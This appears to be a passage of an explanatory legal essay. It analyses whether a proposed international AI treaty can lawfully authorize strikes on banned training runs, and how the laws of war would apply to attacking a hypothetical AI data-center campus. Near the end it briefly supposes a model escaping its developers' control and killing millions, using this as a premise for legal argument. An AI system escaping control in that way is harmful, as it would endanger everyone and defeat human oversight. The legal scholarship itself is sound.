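The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, carries a variant, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose authors describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". Its Article XII is nearly identical, but a 15-member council reviews strikes and decides most matters by majority. This would make it easier to censure a powerful member, but the council still could not authorize force in place of the Security Council.

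Both texts rely on Article 51 of the UN Charter and claim that self-defense may require "pre-emptive actions" against superintelligence. A group of states cannot expand its rights against states outside the group by agreeing on a broad reading of Article 51. But if nearly every UN member joined the treaty, the clause would be serious evidence that states now read the article that way. Without such wide membership, the legal basis for an attack under Article XII has to be the consent of the state whose territory is bombed.

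### Members that consented in advance

Suppose state B has joined the treaty, and one of its companies begins a banned training run at a site protected by armed guards. If B's government asks state A to destroy the site, A may do so, because B consents to the strike at the time. It is less clear whether A may strike if B has said nothing about a strike since joining the treaty.

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids any treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, such as the ban on aggression, when states conclude it. Whether Article XII conflicts with these rules depends on the legal effect of a state's consent.

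Some lawyers hold that force a state has agreed to is not force *against* that state, so a treaty recording the agreement does not conflict with the ban on force. This view explains why a government may invite foreign troops. Other lawyers accept that a state can consent to a particular operation, but regard a standing permission to bomb as an attempt to contract out of the ban. Their view seems more convincing for Article XII, because when B signed, it could not know who would attack, what they would hit or how many people might die.

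If Article XII conflicts with a peremptory norm, the whole treaty would be void, including its limits on training, because the Vienna Convention does not allow states to remove the offending clause and keep the rest. Governments would probably avoid that result by reading Article XII as allowing force only where the Charter already does, but then it would give them no new right to use force.

The best-known modern example of advance consent is Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, a few years after the Rwandan genocide. It gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the Assembly of member governments decides to do so. Supporters say that members consented to this when they joined. Critics answer that the Union, as a regional organization, still needs the Security Council's authorization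 under Article 53 of the UN Charter. In 2005 the African Union accepted that the Council should approve such interventions, though it thought approval could come afterwards in urgent cases.

The African Union has never used Article 4(h). In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi and threatened to invoke the article if the government refused it. Burundi's president said his people would fight the troops, and African leaders decided not to send them without his consent. Even if Article 4(h) is valid, it gives limited support to the MIRI draft, which lets one member decide alone to use force, even over a training run that has not yet hurt anyone.

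A single state can cite such a clause to justify an invasion, as Turkey did in Cyprus. In a 1960 treaty, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the constitution of newly independent Cyprus, and each reserved a right to "take action" to restore it. Turkey cited this right when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek military government. Cyprus had long argued that the clause could not authorize force without violating the UN Charter. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops are still there. The MIRI draft forbids permanent occupation, but this ban would help only if the attacker complied with it.

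### Members that object or leave

Suppose B's government supports the training run and tells A not to attack. A can argue that B made a binding promise and cannot cancel it when it becomes inconvenient. Advance consent would be almost useless if a later objection could override it, since a government that welcomed the strike could ask for it at the time.

That argument supports holding B to its treaty obligations, but it only weakly supports bombing B. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's intervention in the Congo, the International Court of Justice held that the Congolese government could withdraw its consent to Ugandan troops at any time and without formalities. That consent did not come from a treaty, so the judgment does not decide B's case. Still, it is hard to say that a government consents to an airstrike it is actively resisting. If B breaks its promise, A can suspend B's benefits under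 the treaty or take countermeasures, which cannot include force.

B might also withdraw. Under the MIRI draft, it must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its larger chip clusters. Article XV adds that a former member remains subject to Protective Actions. The Vienna Convention normally releases a state from a treaty's obligations once it leaves, but the treaty can provide otherwise. MIRI could defend a clause that required B to finish handing over chips after it left. A clause that still allowed members to bomb B would face the same objections as before, and B's withdrawal would make its refusal even clearer.

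MIRI cites North Korea as a precedent. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and after its nuclear test in 2006 the Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718. But the Council acted under its UN Charter powers, which did not depend on North Korea being a party to the treaty. The resolution also relied on Article 41, which covers only measures short of force.

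### States that never joined

A treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted them. If state C never joined, the limit on training does not bind it, and C does not have to assume that a large training run is a bid for superintelligence. The members' promise not to treat a strike as aggression does not bind C either. C could defend itself against the strike and ask other states to help.

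Yudkowsky has acknowledged that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and has described an alliance that would strike a non-signatory as extraordinary. He cited the Osirak raid as a precedent, but as a legal precedent it counts against his proposal.

David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, calls the proposal a "defensive military coalition". The comparison is only partly apt. NATO members promise to help one another after an armed attack, but they do not claim that their treaty lets them bomb a country for building a technology the members have renounced. India, Pakistan and Israel all acquired nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nobody gained a treaty right to attack them for it. MIRI answers that one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, so even a single failure would be too many. If that is true, it gives C a powerful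 reason to join and the Security Council a powerful reason to act, but it does not make C a party to the treaty.

The coalition would also have milder options than bombing. MIRI argues that the agreement could work without every state joining, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect violations. States are generally free to refuse to sell chips to C, unless they have promised otherwise in a trade agreement. The better these controls work, the harder it is to argue that bombing is necessary.

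### Authorization by the Security Council

The Security Council can act against all three kinds of state, because every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but it does not have to find that anyone broke a treaty. In a 1992 statement, it called the spread of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security, and it could take the same view of dangerous AI training.

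The Council could then order a pause, ban chip sales to the violator or, if it considered such measures inadequate, authorize force. It could also bind all states to the limits on training. Resolution 1540 of 2004 similarly required all states, whichever treaties they had joined, to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Article 103 would then help the enforcers, because obligations under a Council decision prevail over conflicting treaties.

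The Council has no army, so when it approves force, it usually authorizes willing states to use "all necessary means". In November 1990 it gave Iraq until January 15, 1991 to leave Kuwait, and permitted force after that date. A resolution on a data center could likewise set a deadline and name the site. Precise wording would matter because states can disagree about what a resolution permits. The United States and Britain relied on old resolutions to justify bombing Iraq in 1998 and invading it in 2003, but many governments denied that those resolutions still permitted force. MIRI lists the 1998 bombing as a precedent for Protective Actions without mentioning this dispute.

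Authorization would not necessarily make the data center a lawful target. If the strike starts an armed conflict, the targeting rules apply. Under those rules, a site can be attacked only if it contributes to military action, and a company can break a limit on training without making such a contribution. A label in a treaty does not turn a civilian site into a military objective, although MIRI's commentary suggests that other agreements might treat AI data centers as military facilities. Under the draft, members are to minimize harm to civilians only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Unlike the rule of proportionality in attack, the draft sets no upper limit on that harm.

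### When the violator has a veto

The United States or China could veto any resolution against its own data centers. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes under Chapter VII. A permanent member can therefore block even a finding that its training run threatens the peace.

A permanent member of the Security Council can also veto enforcement against an ally. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and the Council warned that it would impose Chapter VII measures if Syria did not comply. When investigators later found that Syrian forces had used chlorine, Russia and China vetoed sanctions. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites without the Council's authorization. Britain claimed a right to use force to relieve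 humanitarian suffering, which most states do not accept.

The members of an AI treaty might try to get around the veto by having the UN Security Council vote on enforcement in advance. The Council has done this with sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, old UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would help the accuser. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, though Iran, Russia and China disputed its validity.

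The Council could in principle authorize force in the same way, to take effect when inspectors confirmed a violation. But the United States and China would have to refrain from vetoing a resolution that might permit the bombing of their own territory. They are more likely to accept one that applies only to other states, which would exempt the states with the most advanced AI projects.

### How the nuclear and chemical treaties handle violations

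The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorize its members to attack a violator. When the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a state has broken its safeguards obligations, it calls on the state to comply and reports the case to the Security Council. It can also cut off technical assistance. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. A state that leaves the treaty must give the Council three months' notice and its reasons, so the Council has a chance to respond. Under the MIRI draft, a departing state notifies only the agreement's own technical body.

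Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can suspend a violator's rights, as they did with Syria's voting rights in 2021, and recommend collective measures "in conformity with international law". They must refer especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council. MIRI modeled the dispute procedure in its proposed treaty partly on this convention, but the proposal also gives one member the right to bomb another, which the convention does not.

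Referral has often failed. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons, and Syria used chemical weapons after promising to give them up. MIRI can fairly say that an AI treaty needs something faster. Its commentary mentions that the United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. Using such a switch would be much easier to defend legally than an airstrike, because each government would have agreed to a specific device at a known site, and using it need not endanger anyone nearby. Permanently disabling the chips might still count as force if the host had withdrawn its consent, so a switch that only paused them would be legally safer.

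## An AI training campus as a wartime target: a worked example

Too little is known about the data centers that Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked to apply every targeting rule to them. An invented campus avoids this problem. Suppose states A and B are at war, A is lawfully defending itself, and both have joined Additional Protocol I. A is considering an attack on a campus in B where a company trains AI models. The campus has these features, and all the figures are illustrative:

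- eight training halls, whose processors all work on one model;
- a separate hall that rents ordinary cloud computing to outside customers;
- a substation that supplies both the campus and a town of 30,000 people;
- 400 staff on the day shift and 80 at night;
- about 150 homes, the nearest of them half a kilometer from the halls.

At full load the campus draws one gigawatt, including cooling. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, lists real sites of about this size. The computers at Stargate Abilene in Texas can draw 824 megawatts, and those at Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known site, draw 1,246 megawatts. Cooling and other equipment usually add 20 to 50 percent. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, planned sites in Wisconsin and Michigan will take power from the grid, while one in Shackelford County, Texas, will have its own gas plant. Only a site on the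 grid could share a substation with a town.

### Dividing the campus into objects

Epoch AI treats neighboring buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data center, even if they are several kilometers apart. But under the targeting rules, each building counts separately. *The Conduct of Hostilities and International Humanitarian Law* (2017), by a study group of the International Law Association, would draw the boundaries between objects as narrowly as reasonably possible.

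A therefore has to assess the eight training halls, the cloud hall and the substation as ten separate objects. Because all eight training halls are used for the same model, good evidence about that model applies to all of them. A has to treat the cloud hall as civilian unless it has information about the hall's customers that shows otherwise.

The substation's status depends mostly on what it powers. If the training halls are used for military work, the substation contributes to that work. If the halls are civilian, A would need to identify another military user of the electricity, such as a nearby base, to treat the substation as a military objective. The staff and the people in the homes are civilians, the staff under the same rules that cover nuclear scientists.

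If B put anti-aircraft guns beside the halls, the guns would be military objectives, but they would be weak evidence that the halls were too. In the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's *Partial Award* on the Hirgigo power station, the majority took nearby anti-aircraft guns as a sign that Eritrea's military thought the station mattered to the war. Hans van Houtte disagreed, partly because missiles had been in the area long before construction began. His doubts apply even more strongly to a data center, because after the attacks of 2026 any government at war has reason to defend an expensive civilian one.

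### Does computing power show a military purpose?

If B's army has never used the campus, A could attack it only under the purpose criterion, which covers an object's intended future military use. Two articles from July 2026 differ on the evidence A would need.

Alcala and Nasu argue in their Lieber Institute article that a data center may qualify as a military objective before the military uses it. Military ownership of the equipment, or a contract for its military use, can be enough to show what the enemy intends. They add that privately owned machines could also qualify if they have specific capabilities that would serve a military interest. One of their examples is a computer powerful enough to run battlefield simulations in real time, which an army might use instead of its own.

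Michael Schmitt's Just Security primer sets a stricter test, under which a reasonable commander must have evidence reliable enough to conclude that the enemy will use the object for military purposes. Schmitt rules out speculation, worst-case assumptions and "mere capacity for conversion".

The International Law Association study group, which included Schmitt, took much the same position as he did. It required clear indications about a specific object, though not proof beyond reasonable doubt. It gave the example of the Falklands War of 1982, when the British government had a general power to requisition British merchant ships. That power alone did not make every merchant ship a military objective. A ship could become one before it carried any troops, but only once it was possible to tell that the government would requisition that particular ship. The same reasoning applies to Russia's decrees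 on private data centers.

A should also specify which future use it fears. B's army might adopt the model now in training, run a different model in the halls, or take the processors for simulations. The processors' capacity is some evidence that the army could do either of the last two, but it is no evidence that the army wants the model now in training.

There is a reasonable argument for Alcala and Nasu's approach. A data center can switch to military work in an afternoon without looking any different, so if A waits for reliable evidence, it may find out late. A car factory, by comparison, needs months to start making tanks, and the enemy may notice the new machinery.

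But every large AI campus has similar capacity, so if capacity were enough, the outbreak of war could make them all potential targets. The campus also cannot move, so if the army takes over its processors for simulations, A can wait for evidence of this before attacking. Waiting is riskier if the army wants the model itself, since B can copy the finished weights elsewhere. But then A needs evidence of the army's plans for that model, which it cannot get by measuring the processors.

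Alcala and Nasu also warn against presuming that a data center is targetable. They require a good-faith judgment that it contributes to military action and that attacking it would bring a definite advantage. They and Schmitt might therefore agree about most real sites. They could disagree if A knew that B's army was short of computing power and that only three private campuses in B could supply it. Under Alcala and Nasu's reasoning, all three might be military objectives, while Schmitt would want to know which one the army was going to use. Schmitt's test seems the better reading of the law, because "purpose" means the enemy's intended use of an object, not every possible use.

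A general-purpose model still in training is most comparable to Schmitt's example of ordinary electronic parts in a Russian warehouse. A drone maker could use the parts, but they remain civilian until the army has bought them or someone has definitely committed them to military production. A model that B's army could license, but has not decided to, is in the same position.

### What a delay is worth

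Even if B's army plans to use the model, the attack must offer a definite military advantage. The study group rejected the view that such an advantage follows almost automatically from destroying an object that contributes to military action. The advantage of attacking a training campus is mainly delay, and the length of that delay depends on what B has left after the attack.

Suppose the training run takes 100 days and A attacks on day 60, when 40 days of work remain. Suppose also that moving the work takes B ten days, and that a site with half as many processors takes twice as long. (Real training runs do not scale this neatly.)

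| What B has left | Days from the attack to a finished model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A current copy of the model and a free site of the same size | 50 | 10 days |
| A current copy and a free site half as large | 90 | 50 days |
| No copy, but a free site of the same size | 110 | 70 days |
| A current copy, but no suitable site | Depends on repair or rebuilding | Possibly more than a year |

The last row is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, the sites it tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Repairing damaged halls might be quicker, but a country at war might struggle to buy new chips.

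A may not know which row applies. Copies of the weights are easy to hide, and outsiders do not have a full list of the world's computing sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a campus that is irreplaceable this year may have several equivalents next year, at least in a country that can keep building.

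Lawyers disagree about whether the halls can still be a military objective if B has a replacement. Alcala and Nasu say that even very valuable computers may not be military objectives if the enemy has several alternatives, but UNIDIR would assess the advantage without regard to backup arrangements. In the study group's example, an attacker who destroys an internet router may gain nothing, because the network immediately sends the data by another path. A training run cannot move that fast, so destroying the halls would usually gain A at least a few days, though those days may bring little advantage.

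The value of the delay also depends on when B's army would use the model. An advantage does not have to be immediate, but the study group would exclude a remote advantage at some unknown future time from the proportionality assessment. A 50-day delay could keep B's army from using the model in an offensive planned for next month, but it has no definite military value today if the army hopes to use a successor to the model in five years.

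The model's developers may not know whether it will be any good until they have trained and tested it. A does not need certainty, and it could point to an earlier version that already helps B's officers. But if A knows only that bigger models are often better, it is guessing at the military effect, and Van Houtte thought a hypothetical effect on the war was not enough.

Some lawyers would also demand more certainty for proportionality than for the definition of a military objective, because the proportionality rule requires a "concrete and direct" advantage and the definition only a "definite" one. On that reading, a delay to an untested model might make the halls a military objective but justify very little harm to civilians. The study group recorded support both for this reading and for the view that the two phrases mean much the same.

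### A purely commercial model

Suppose first that the company is training a model for office work and programming, and that B's army has no plans to use it. All ten objects on the campus are then civilian, so A may not attack them, even at a time when it expects no deaths.

Past training does not make a data center a target. If A argues that the company's previous model already helps B's army, A would still have to show that B is using the campus, or will use it, to run or update that model for the army.

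The answer would change if there were reliable evidence, such as a cabinet order, that B had decided to give the army this model or these halls. A speech by B's president about AI and national greatness would not be enough.

### A model under contract for military planning

Now suppose B's army has signed a firm contract to use the finished model to plan supply movements and air operations, starting in 40 days. The company will also sell the model to ordinary customers. A has a copy of the contract, which names the campus.

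The training halls now make an effective contribution to military action, even though the model also has civilian customers. This would be less clear if the contract only gave the army an option to buy. Alcala and Nasu might accept an option as a sign of intended use, but under Schmitt's test, A would need evidence that the army was going to exercise it.

A must then compare the delay with the civilian harm it expects. Suppose its planners expect an attack to kill 30 staff during the day or six at night. They also expect the town to lose power for a day but no one to die as a result, and they expect no damage to the cloud hall or the homes.

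If B has no other site that could finish the model within 50 days of the planned date, and its army needs the model for an offensive, six deaths would probably not be excessive. If B has a free site of the same size and the army has no operation planned, the attack would make the army's planning slightly worse for ten days. Thirty deaths would be very hard to justify for that, and even six might be too many. Reasonable commanders could disagree about cases in between. The most important fact is whether B can finish the model elsewhere in time.

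A must also reduce the harm where it can. If attacking the army's own planning center would give a similar advantage with less danger to civilians, A must attack that instead. If an attack at night would cause the same delay as one by day, A must attack at night if feasible. It must also consider a warning that would let the staff leave. The risk that engineers would use the warning to copy the weights is a serious objection if the only copy is on the campus, but a weak one if A already believes there are copies elsewhere.

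The halls may lose their status as a military objective when training ends. If the company sends the finished weights to the army's own computers and has no further military work, the halls no longer contribute to military action, and their past use does not make them a lawful target for A. If the contract also requires the company to update the model on the campus, the halls remain a military objective. A therefore needs up-to-date information about the contract and the progress of the work.

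### A military project beside hospital systems

In the third version, B's defense ministry owns the eight training halls and is training a model there to select targets for its missile forces. The cloud hall holds patient records and runs the laboratory and pharmacy systems of ten hospitals. The training halls are clearly military objectives, and a long delay to the project could be a large military advantage.

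The cloud hall is a separate building and remains civilian, but an attack could still harm patients because the hall depends on the same substation as the military project. Suppose A's planners expect a night attack that also cuts the power to kill six staff. They also expect one patient to die if the hospitals have a tested copy of their systems at another site, or 50 to die over two days from wrong prescriptions and delayed treatment if the hospitals have no copy.

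The planners must therefore weigh about seven deaths in one case and 56 in the other, for the same military advantage. If the attack would only delay the project by ten days, 56 deaths would almost certainly be excessive. If it would keep the system out of a missile campaign that was about to begin, A would have a serious argument that even 56 deaths would not be excessive. So whether the attack is lawful could depend on the hospitals' backup arrangements, and a reasonable commander would have to use the available information to find out about them.

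The harm to civilians depends much less on how many customers lose service than on what they use it for. Moffet and Travers write that a fire at an OVHcloud data center in Strasbourg in 2021 took 3.6 million webpages offline. Losing most webpages would only inconvenience people, but the failure of one hospital's pharmacy system could kill patients.

#### Comparing methods by civilian harm

The duty to take precautions requires A to compare the civilian harm it expects from each feasible method that offers a similar advantage. The duty does not favor any type of weapon in itself.

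An attack on the training halls endangers the people inside, but the hospital systems may keep running if the power stays on. An attack on the substation may kill fewer staff but cuts power to the town and the hospital systems. A cyber operation limited to the military halls may injure nobody, though A would have to consider whether it could spread to the cloud hall.

A must choose the cyber operation over a bomb if the operation is feasible and would delay the project for about as long. If the operation would stop work for only two days, A does not have to choose it, but the longer delay from a bomb must still justify the greater harm to civilians.

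A also may not deliberately delete the hospitals' records. The study group disagreed on whether data in general is an object, but all its members agreed that the special protection of medical facilities extends to their data.

B could have avoided much of this danger. Just Security suggests that an army that has to share a data center should at least avoid one that stores critical civilian data, such as health records. South Korea keeps sensitive military documents in a dedicated defense data center, so North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian data and services.

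### Is preventing a catastrophe a military advantage?

Suppose A's scientists believe that the model could escape its developers' control and kill millions of people. A's government may care more about stopping the training run than about anything else in the war. Whether stopping the run counts as a military advantage depends on how the deaths would occur.

If B's army plans to use the model to attack A's cities, preventing that attack is a military advantage in the ordinary sense, because it deprives enemy forces of a weapon. A may weigh the scale of the expected attack, as it could with a missile warhead, but it would still need good evidence that the model was capable of such an attack.

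A purely commercial model might escape by accident, but it still makes no contribution to B's military action. The halls therefore fail the first part of the definition, whatever A would gain by destroying them. They probably fail the second part as well. The study group describes military advantage mainly as gaining ground and weakening the enemy's armed forces. It does not discuss catastrophes, but preventing an industrial accident does not weaken an enemy army.

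The best argument for a wider reading is that an escaped system could kill A's soldiers along with everyone else, so stopping it would protect A's forces. When Australia and New Zealand joined Additional Protocol I, they declared that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces. But a flood or an epidemic in B could also kill A's soldiers, and it would be odd to call a dam or a laboratory a military objective for that reason. The argument also doesn't show that the halls contribute to B's military action.

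The purpose of A's war would not make the campus a lawful target either, even if A is fighting partly to prevent a catastrophe that the campus could cause. A war aim belongs to the law on the use of force and does not add objects to the list of lawful targets. The Lieber Institute's *Jus ad Bellum and Jus in Bello Targeting* notes some authority for the view that attacking something other than a military objective can also violate necessity and proportionality in self-defense. A could therefore break both the law of targeting and the law on the use of force by attacking a civilian campus.

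In the hardest case, B's army has contracted to use the model for planning, so the halls are a military objective, but A wants to attack mainly because the model might escape. The Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) suggests analyzing attacks on dual-use objects under the law on dual-purpose attacks. A's attack would literally have two purposes, one military and one not. If delaying the army's planning is enough to justify the expected civilian harm, A's other motive does not make the attack unlawful. If a ten-day delay cannot justify 30 deaths, A cannot also count the millions of lives it hopes to save, because the proportionality rule weighs civilian harm only against military advantage.

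That result is difficult to accept if A's scientists are right, since 30 deaths are few compared with millions. A supporter of the attack could argue that a rule meant to protect civilians should not prevent a state from saving so many of them. The main objection is that A alone would be judging its enemy, based on an untested prediction. If such a prediction could justify killing civilians, the protection of everyone near an advanced AI project would depend on how dangerous the enemy believed it to be.
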